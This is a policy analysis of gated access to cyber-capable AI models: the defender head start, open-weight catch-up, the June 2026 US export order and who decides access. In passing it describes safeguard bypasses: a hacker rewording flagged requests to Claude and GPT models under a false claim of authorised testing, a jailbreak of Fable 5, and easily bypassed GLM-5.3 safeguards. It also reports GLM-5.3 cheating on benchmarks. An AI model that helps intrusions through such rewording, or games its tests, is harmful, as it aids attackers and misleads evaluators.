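All 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing have their headquarters in the United States. In the spring, OpenAI began briefing US agencies and close US allies on GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, which cites Axios. The allies were the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

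On 2 June, Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. BT became the first British company to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of unnamed Indian organisations had joined. Anthropic said that most of the new members also provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. But a foreign partner is unlikely to scan software that a country's own companies and ministries wrote for local use.

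A day after the expansion, Chatham House warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American firms for their cybersecurity. It added that close ties to the United States or China would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The EU agency ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

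American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that over 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest US firms, would regain access.

ENISA was able to turn to a second supplier, OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* that ENISA has used OpenAI's models to find flaws in software that EU institutions share, and that OpenAI says all the flaws have since been fixed. Having two suppliers protects an agency if one company withdraws, but gives less protection against another US order, which could cover both.

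Ukraine's case shows that a country can get help quickly when a supplier wants to provide it. OpenAI announced free access for the Ukrainian government on 23 September, three weeks after it launched the $1 billion programme. Ukraine's incident response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and energy companies. The BBC, which Stan cites, named GPT-5.6 Sol as part of the deal. Anyone can buy that model, so the main benefits may be free use and looser safeguards for defensive work.

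Chinese and Russian firms cannot use any of Anthropic's models. They can use Chinese models, but these were considerably weaker when Mosk compared them. GLM-5.2, one of the best of these, scored 21.4 on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mosk likens the exclusion to an export control imposed by a private company.

The exclusion also affects people outside China. Attackers build networks of infected devices by taking over large numbers of routers made by Chinese companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Someone in Europe who owns one of these routers does not benefit from the manufacturer's exclusion, and may be harmed by attacks launched through other people's routers. Outside researchers reported more flaws in Chinese products after April, but Mosk's estimate relies on very few of those flaws.

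### What the AI companies and vendors earn

Anthropic and OpenAI can gain commercially from these programmes, whatever their reasons for restricting the models. A partner that has used free credits to build its security work around Mythos has a reason to start paying when the credits run out. It could switch, since a well-designed harness can run on another company's model, but its staff will have learned how Mythos behaves, and switching would require new vetting.

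The programmes also bring in distributors. Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. OpenAI's partners pay it each time a customer uses a product that runs on its models. Briefings and free access can start relationships with governments that later buy other services.

Anthropic may also benefit from the publicity. It expanded Glasswing in the same week in June that it announced plans to sell shares to the public. The timing does not show that one caused the other, and a company preparing to sell shares would also have reasons to avoid a scandal over a dangerous product.

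Restricting a model also costs its developer sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale while demand was high, and has since cut the price of its Mythos models by about two-thirds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its revenue from cyber programmes. If each of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces spent $15,000 on scans, OpenAI would take in $30 million, or 3% of the $1 billion it has pledged. Revenue could be far higher, because security vendors that build products on the models would each spend much more than $15,000. The pledge would also cost OpenAI less than $1 billion if its prices include a profit.

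The best-measured market effect is on bug bounties, where established researchers moved away from members' code. There is no comparable study of whether admitted security vendors have taken customers from their rivals.

Security vendors have also campaigned for wider access. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential* that more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, published an open letter on 27 August urging AI developers to provide responsible access and help with using it. OpenAI announced its subsidy a week later. A company's position on gated access may depend partly on whether it already has access, because vendors that have it profit from being among the few, while those still waiting would profit from more open rules.

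## Does holding the models back give defenders a head start?

Gated access gives defenders a head start if they can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get a model that is about as good. A fix installed later may still be worth having, but gating did not get it in place before attackers had such a model.

The software makers that got Mythos Preview in April probably had a head start of about five to seven months. Organisations that patch slowly or got access later had much less usable time.

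### Working out the head start

How long attackers wait for comparable models depends mostly on open-weight models, because nobody can ban a user who runs the model on their own computers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months (about 28 weeks at the midpoint) behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

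Suppose a company scans its code at a steady rate for all 28 weeks. It needs two weeks to fix a flaw, and its users need six weeks to install the fix. Only flaws found by the end of week 20 are closed in time, so 20/28, or 71%, of the findings benefit from the head start. The two-week figure is close to Anthropic's average for patching serious flaws, and the six-week figure is close to Verizon's median for fixing flaws that attackers are known to use.

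The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a head start of 17 weeks (about four months), the low end of an estimate AISI published in July.

| Time to fix | Time to install | Closed in time, 28 weeks | Closed in time, 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 week, with automatic updates | 89% | 82% |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 71% | 53% |
| 13 weeks, about the full 90 days | 6 weeks | 32% | None |
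| 13 weeks | 13 weeks, with quarterly maintenance | 7% | None |
| 26 weeks | 6 weeks | None | None |

A browser maker with automatic updates loses little when the head start shrinks to four months. A hospital that must wait for a supplier's patch and then for a maintenance window gains almost nothing even from the longer head start. The table also slightly overstates the benefit, because six weeks is a median. About half the users would still be exposed in week 28 to a flaw found in week 20.

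Defenders tend to find flaws at an uneven rate. Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious ones in about the first month. Finding flaws early helps, because one found in week 4 can take 13 weeks to fix and six to install and still be closed by week 23. But finding many at once also creates a queue, and flaws near the back may miss the deadline.

Joining later also shortens the head start. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had already missed eight of the 28 weeks. Fixing and installing needed another eight, which left 12 weeks of useful scanning. Freelance researchers who applied when Anthropic opened its new tiers on 6 October were 26 weeks late.

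Each stronger model gives defenders a new head start. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive around 24 May 2027 if Epoch's gap holds. A company that needs eight weeks to develop and install fixes would need to finish its scans by the end of March. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

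This newer head start is less secure than the one in April. The public can buy Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. An attacker can end the wait early by getting round those safeguards or by taking over an approved account.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

Once developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and this now takes much less skill than it used to. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They gave it fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

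The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment had cost over $100,000, so $1,000 would not have been enough for a beginner without that preparation. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a week is much longer than 12 hours, and many organisations take far more than a week to install an update. Keeping the source code private is only a partial defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model used them to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

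Once a fix becomes public, defenders therefore face a second deadline. In the spring, turning a fix into an exploit took time and expertise, or access to one of the strongest closed models. By September, an open-weight model could do it for Firefox. Users had a safer period to install fixes released early in the head start, a benefit of gating that the table leaves out. But an organisation that installs fixes slowly may be worse off when a maker publishes hundreds at once, because each fix it has not installed points attackers to a flaw they might not have found otherwise.

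Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. This is easier for a company than for an open-source project that works in public.

### What "six to seven months behind" means

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models compares test scores and does not predict when attacks will happen. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one index. It then measured how long after closed models the best open-weight model reached the same score.

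The estimated head start depends on where the count starts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October to late March or April, around the launch of Mythos Preview, which would make GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's files around the end of August, so the head start on Mythos Preview would have been under five months. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release instead gives January or February, before Mythos Preview launched. GLM-5.3 would then fall short of Mythos Preview, and the head start would have lasted longer.

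Government testers have measured the gap in other ways. AISI explained its July estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and returned to the question on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
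|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2, June | Claude Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, files released in November | Claude Mythos 5, June | 5 months |

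Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It narrowed by July and has broadly held since.

An average score can hide a gap in the ability that matters most. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into working exploits. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 bugs to run code of its own choosing, while the leading models succeeded with 20 on average. Kimi K3 was far behind Mythos Preview on this skill, even though other tests from the same summer put open-weight models only a few months behind.

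Scores can also be too high. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). AISI probably made the opposite error in its July tests. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them.

A real attacker also has to rent or buy hardware, build a harness, choose targets and evade defenders, who are absent from AISI's simulated networks. These obstacles would make real attacks come later than the benchmarks suggest. Other attackers will not have to wait for an open-weight model, because they can jailbreak a closed one or, like some governments, build their own.

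### Anthropic's June forecast

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

According to Anthropic, the first such model came sooner. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026) that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

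*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in a similar way, but Google can still withdraw its model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had been warning about such a release for months, so outside tests are better evidence. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new test networks. On one small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these results are about equal. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Neither model broke into the Zero Energy network, though OpenAI's Astra models did.

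The forecast was right about the danger but put the date a little too late. A comparable open-weight model arrived in August according to Anthropic, or in November by AISI's stricter comparison. It is more doubtful that "many" companies have such models. OpenAI already had one when Anthropic made the forecast, Z.ai and Moonshot have since followed, and the forecast period has six months left.

The first head start lasted about 21 weeks if GLM-5.3 ended it around the end of August. In that case, an organisation that joined Glasswing in June and needed eight weeks to fix flaws and install the patches had only about five weeks to scan for flaws it could patch in time.

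### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave the idea behind gating a name in 2025. In IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, "differential access" means deciding who gets an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The paper describes three approaches:

- **Promote Access**, for low-risk capabilities, encourages as many people as possible to use them.
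- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk capabilities, controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- **Deny by Default**, for the highest risks, refuses everyone except a few.

Even under the strictest approach, the developer should give defenders priority so that they can prepare for adversaries having something similar. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was close to the Deny by Default approach, while OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.4-Cyber was a form of Manage Access. A developer can move a capability between approaches as the risk changes, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.

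Anthropic and OpenAI agree that defenders need a head start but disagree about how many should get early access. Anthropic started with a small group, while OpenAI prefers wider access with safeguards that vary by user, an approach it calls "controlled acceleration". The calculation gives some support to both. A few software makers with automatic updates can protect millions of people before the head start ends. But they cannot fix a utility's own code, and if the utility has to wait for the second or third round of admissions, the head start may end before it can fix that code itself.

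Holding back a model can also give its developer time to build safeguards, as Anthropic did before it released Fable 5. This benefit does not depend on how fast anyone patches.

Mozilla makes the most optimistic case, writing in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Software makers used to accept that they could not find every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and a model can find nearly all of them, even a short head start could have lasting benefits.

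Epoch's Firefox experiment is a reason for caution about how much a head start helps defenders. Months after Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws found with Mythos Preview, the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it. The earlier fixes may well still have made the attack harder.

The researchers who coined the term "differential access" have since criticised how companies apply it. Writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, they argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that the companies cannot see the whole threat because some intelligence about attackers is classified. Access speeds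 up the search for flaws, but in most rows of the table the time is spent fixing the flaws and installing the fixes.

### Joshua Saxe's case against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe took the opposite view on 1 July, a few weeks after a US order forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that strong closed models should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

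Saxe first argues that defenders are better placed to use AI. They far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They also have more to gain. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, so a better model adds little for them, while defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt one quickly.

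Supporters of gating can reply that these advantages are spread very unevenly. A water company doesn't have Google's engineers, and an attacker can pick the weakest target. Supporters can add that skilled teams are the wrong group to worry about, because the best case for restrictions, as Baloo told Help Net Security, concerns less skilled attackers.

Saxe also argues that attackers will mostly avoid closed models, because the makers monitor usage and can ban users. Attackers can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Restricting closed models would then mainly hold back defenders.

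Anthropic would answer that gaining those few months is the whole purpose of gating. The two sides accept nearly the same facts but disagree about what the time is worth. Saxe thinks a few months is too short to justify keeping good tools from most defenders, while Anthropic sees it as long enough for partners to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The calculation suggests that Anthropic is right about fast software makers, but that Saxe is closer to the truth about organisations that take four months or more to fix flaws and install the fixes.

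Saxe also says that stopping the spread of these abilities would require more cooperation between the United States and China than exists. This is a good argument against trying to stop the spread permanently, but a weaker one against a temporary delay, which Anthropic arranged by itself. Z.ai has made the delay harder to defend politically. Baptista and Chen reported that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos and said that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools.

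The most useful part of Saxe's essay may be its list of what to fix: administrator pages exposed to the internet, missing multi-factor authentication, old software with known flaws, accounts with too many permissions, networks without internal barriers, and broken logging. Defenders can fix all of these without a restricted model. These fixes also protect against attacks that searching for new flaws would not prevent.

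Since June, the companies have moved some way towards Saxe's position by selling their strongest models to the public. But their safeguards still block much of the security work Saxe wants defenders to be able to do.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

The most detailed case comes from the security company OALABS, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the hacker gave vague instructions to two general-access models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which looked for exposed services and likely flaws, wrote exploit code and collected data. The hacker was not very careful and edited a CV on the server used for the attacks, which revealed their full name and location.

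This is evidence against Saxe's claim that attackers are unlikely to rely on monitored models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker claimed to be doing an authorised test, reworded the flagged requests and carried on. Monitoring could work better than it did here, but a system that checks only the wording of requests will struggle to distinguish attackers from honest testers, who would write much the same thing.

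The hacker in this case only had to claim permission, while an applicant for a restricted tier has to prove who they are. An identity check might have deterred someone this careless, or made them easier to trace afterwards. But the hacker used two unrestricted models, both weaker than Mythos Preview, so keeping Mythos Preview off the market would not have prevented these attacks. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer.

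Another case fits Saxe's argument better. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, an open-source agent can also run on a closed model.

The AI companies' own misuse reports are less dramatic. Saxe wrote in July that reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft showed AI mostly improving existing methods, especially for researching targets and writing deceptive messages. Saxe was arguing that the danger is exaggerated, and the summary predates GLM-5.3. The companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they cannot see what people do with open-weight models on private computers.

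Official warnings were more urgent. In June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies said AI models were only months away from greatly accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

The autumn was the first real test, because attackers could now download GLM-5.3. Over a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. Then a rush of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting system GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument, but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word.

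Black October is weak evidence for either side. Most of the news was about disclosed flaws, and defenders using AI would also disclose flaws. Reports of break-ins increased too, including one of a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but a break-in after GLM-5.3's release does not show that the model was involved. Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

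The best evidence on the benefits of gating is also incomplete. Mosk found no clear change in how many flaws attackers exploited in Glasswing members' products, which could mean that the fixes prevented few attacks or that attackers would have exploited more flaws without them.

### The comparison with encryption controls

Critics of gating often point to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Browser makers offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a weaker one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using his colleagues' computers when they were idle. Foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption, and the US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

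The parallel with encryption is closest for the export order of June 2026, which divided users by nationality and cut off ENISA, a defender. It is weaker for gated access in general, partly because encryption mainly protects its users, unlike an exploit-writing model.

The two policies also have different aims. The US government restricted encryption partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, and a policy that only delayed the spread of encryption would eventually fail to achieve that. Gating can succeed even if it only delays the spread of cyber-capable models, provided that defenders use the time.

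Copies of a leading AI model are also easier to control than copies of an encryption method. An encryption method is published mathematics that a good programmer can write in a few pages of code. A leading AI model is extremely expensive to train, and its maker can keep it on its own servers, so restrictions can hold until a competitor builds an equivalent. Once a competitor releases an equivalent model with open weights, controlling copies becomes much more like controlling encryption.

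The encryption controls are, however, a warning about restrictions that outlive their purpose. In 2015, 15 years after the controls had eased, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick a browser into using them, which became known as the FREAK attack. A safeguard that stops a defender from testing an exploit could become a similar leftover. It gives defenders time while attackers have no comparable model. Once attackers can download a model that does the same work without refusing, as they now can for some of what Mythos Preview did in April, the safeguard protects against fewer attackers but delays just as many defenders.

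## Who decides who gets access, and what holds them to account?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their restricted models. They write the criteria, judge the applications and choose when to withdraw access. The US government can override them, as it did in June 2026, and since then it has also had a say in who gets some models first. Applicants who think either has treated them unfairly can do little about it.

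### What the companies publish about their decisions

Anthropic reviews appeals and lets rejected applicants reapply, while OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check. Neither company appears to offer external review, or to publish how many applicants it rejects and why. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether small or foreign firms fare worse than large American ones. Publishing a table of approvals and rejections every few months, broken down by tier, country and size of organisation, would answer much of this without helping attackers.

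Conflicts of interest get even less attention. Both companies have their own code scanners, so a start-up with a rival scanner needs a competitor's permission to build on the strongest models. Under Anthropic's rules for firms that serve clients, the start-up must also get each service approved, so Anthropic may learn about the product before the start-up's customers do. Neither company seems to have a public rule on who handles such an application or whether its product staff may see it. Similar concerns arise when an applicant competes with a partner that already has access.

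Neither company is known to have rejected a rival for commercial reasons. Anthropic's first partners included Google and Microsoft, which make competing models, so it does not exclude every competitor. But Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and a small scanner company has nothing comparable to offer. Competition law might help a rejected rival, but the rival would usually have to show that the model's maker dominates a market, and the case could easily outlast several generations of models.

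OpenAI has at least said it wants wide access. The first aim of the action plan in its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April, is to "democratize" cyber defence by giving trusted people across society the tools they need, though OpenAI still decides who counts as trusted.

Six AI companies are due to hire outside auditors, but probably not to check how they treat applicants for access. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. They have until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Monitoring model safety would not necessarily include reviewing how a company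 treats applicants, and nothing announced so far suggests that the auditors will do so.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a government licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

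Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply and could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released them | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals | Nobody |
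| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations | Mythos 5: over 100 US institutions. Fable 5: nobody |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | As before, until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed the rest |

Lutnick did not give Anthropic details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the very different accounts the two sides later gave of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. Its *Statement on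 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the trick as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Amazon does not seem to have published its report, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

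Amazon, which gave the warning, had conflicting interests. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, belongs to Project Glasswing and develops its own AI models. A shutdown would cost Amazon money as an investor but might help it as a competitor. A government that acts on one company's report should therefore have someone independent check it first. Officials were well placed to check this one because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, objected that a model could pass this review and then become unavailable because a company complained.

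The approved list came after two weeks of daily talks. Organisations on it could share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff regained access. Commerce did not say how many organisations would be on the list or how it had chosen them, according to GovConWire. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at over 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reinstate the licence requirement, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

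Foreign organisations did not know when they would get access. Semafor reported that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Even after Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5, so the government still influenced the choice of customers.

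When Anthropic got the models back, it promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, so ordinary customers, including defenders, bore some of the burden of ending the dispute.

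In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis warned Europeans against seeing the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. That seems right, since American customers lost the models the same evening. But American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and a European agency that could not use it would have had much the same problem whatever the motive.

### Can using a model count as an export?

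The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, so lawyers could examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter. Commerce can use such a letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This is fast because it avoids the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

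Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. It did not say which military uses it feared. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

Under US rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is deemed to have exported it to that person's country. This could plausibly apply when a foreign engineer at Anthropic works with the model's files. An ordinary customer only sends a question and gets an answer. The Harvard essay calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of technology, especially since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

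Commerce could reply that each answer gives away a little of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The essay's response is that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. Commerce's better argument, according to Rozenshtein, is that an answer can itself be controlled technology if it helps somebody build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

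In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that Congress doubted existing law covered it. Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the June order had a plausible legal basis, more plausible than that of the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case was no longer urgent, and the courts do not appear to have settled the question. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. The next company to receive such a letter would probably have to comply before arguing against it, as Anthropic did.

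### Planning for the next suspension

An 18-day suspension does little harm to some kinds of work but disrupts others immediately. A firm with two people on triage, who can check about 21 findings a week, would have had enough work for the whole period if it had 54 unchecked findings when the model was suspended. A red team halfway through a test would have had to stop or change models that evening. A team investigating a break-in would have had the least time to adapt.

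Contracts can limit the financial damage but cannot keep the model running. Suppliers' terms normally excuse them for obeying a legal order, and no customer can pay a company to break one. A customer can still ask for:

- prompt notice of a suspension, with as much of the reason as the supplier may share
- a refund or extension for credits that would otherwise expire
- a period in which to copy out its transcripts and findings
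- clear rules on what happens to stored data if access never returns.

Firms that use a restricted model for clients need protection in their contracts with those clients too. A consultancy that has promised a test "using Mythos 5.2" by a certain date can't keep that promise if the model becomes unavailable before then. It is much better protected if the contract promises a test without naming the model and lets the consultancy change models or extend the deadline.

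The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need a way to establish the nationality of people who use AI. If a future order again covers only foreign nationals, a supplier might be able to keep serving customers that can separate their users by nationality. This would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had no time to set up such an arrangement. Employment law also limits what an employer may ask and do about nationality, so a company should take legal advice before building a register of users' nationalities.

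The right fallback depends on why access ended:

| Cause | What should still work |
|---|---|
| A government order that names one model | The same maker's other models |
| The maker removes the organisation | Another maker's model, if the organisation already has approval |
| A US order that covers several makers | An open-weight model on the organisation's own computers, or a supplier outside the United States |

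Open-weight models are weaker, but they are the only option in the table that nobody can withdraw. The organisation should test its choice by switching off the restricted model for a day, without warning the team, and recording which jobs stop. It should also keep its findings, prompts and harness somewhere that does not depend on the model's maker, because recovering from a lost account will take much longer if the only copy of the work is inside it.

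### How the White House came to share the decision

The export order that Anthropic received on 12 June was unusual because the government compelled a company to act in public. The government has mostly worked less visibly. On 26 June, the day Lutnick sent the list of approved Mythos users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI did this without an export order, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration had put pressure on it.

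The formal basis for this cooperation is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides, after classified tests, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

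Critics replied that companies could hardly refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice, although the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics. The treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 supports that description. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold very strong models to the public between September and November, so the government has not used its influence to keep every such model off the market.

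If open-weight models are about 28 weeks behind the best closed ones, waiting the full 30 days would use up 15% of defenders' head start before the first hospital or software maker could begin scanning. The government would have the model during that month, and it runs many important systems. But outside organisations would do most of the fixing, and those that patch slowly need that month.

Outsiders cannot check how the arrangement works because the administration did not publish the detailed framework it finished in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small developer might have to follow rules that only its bigger rivals have read.

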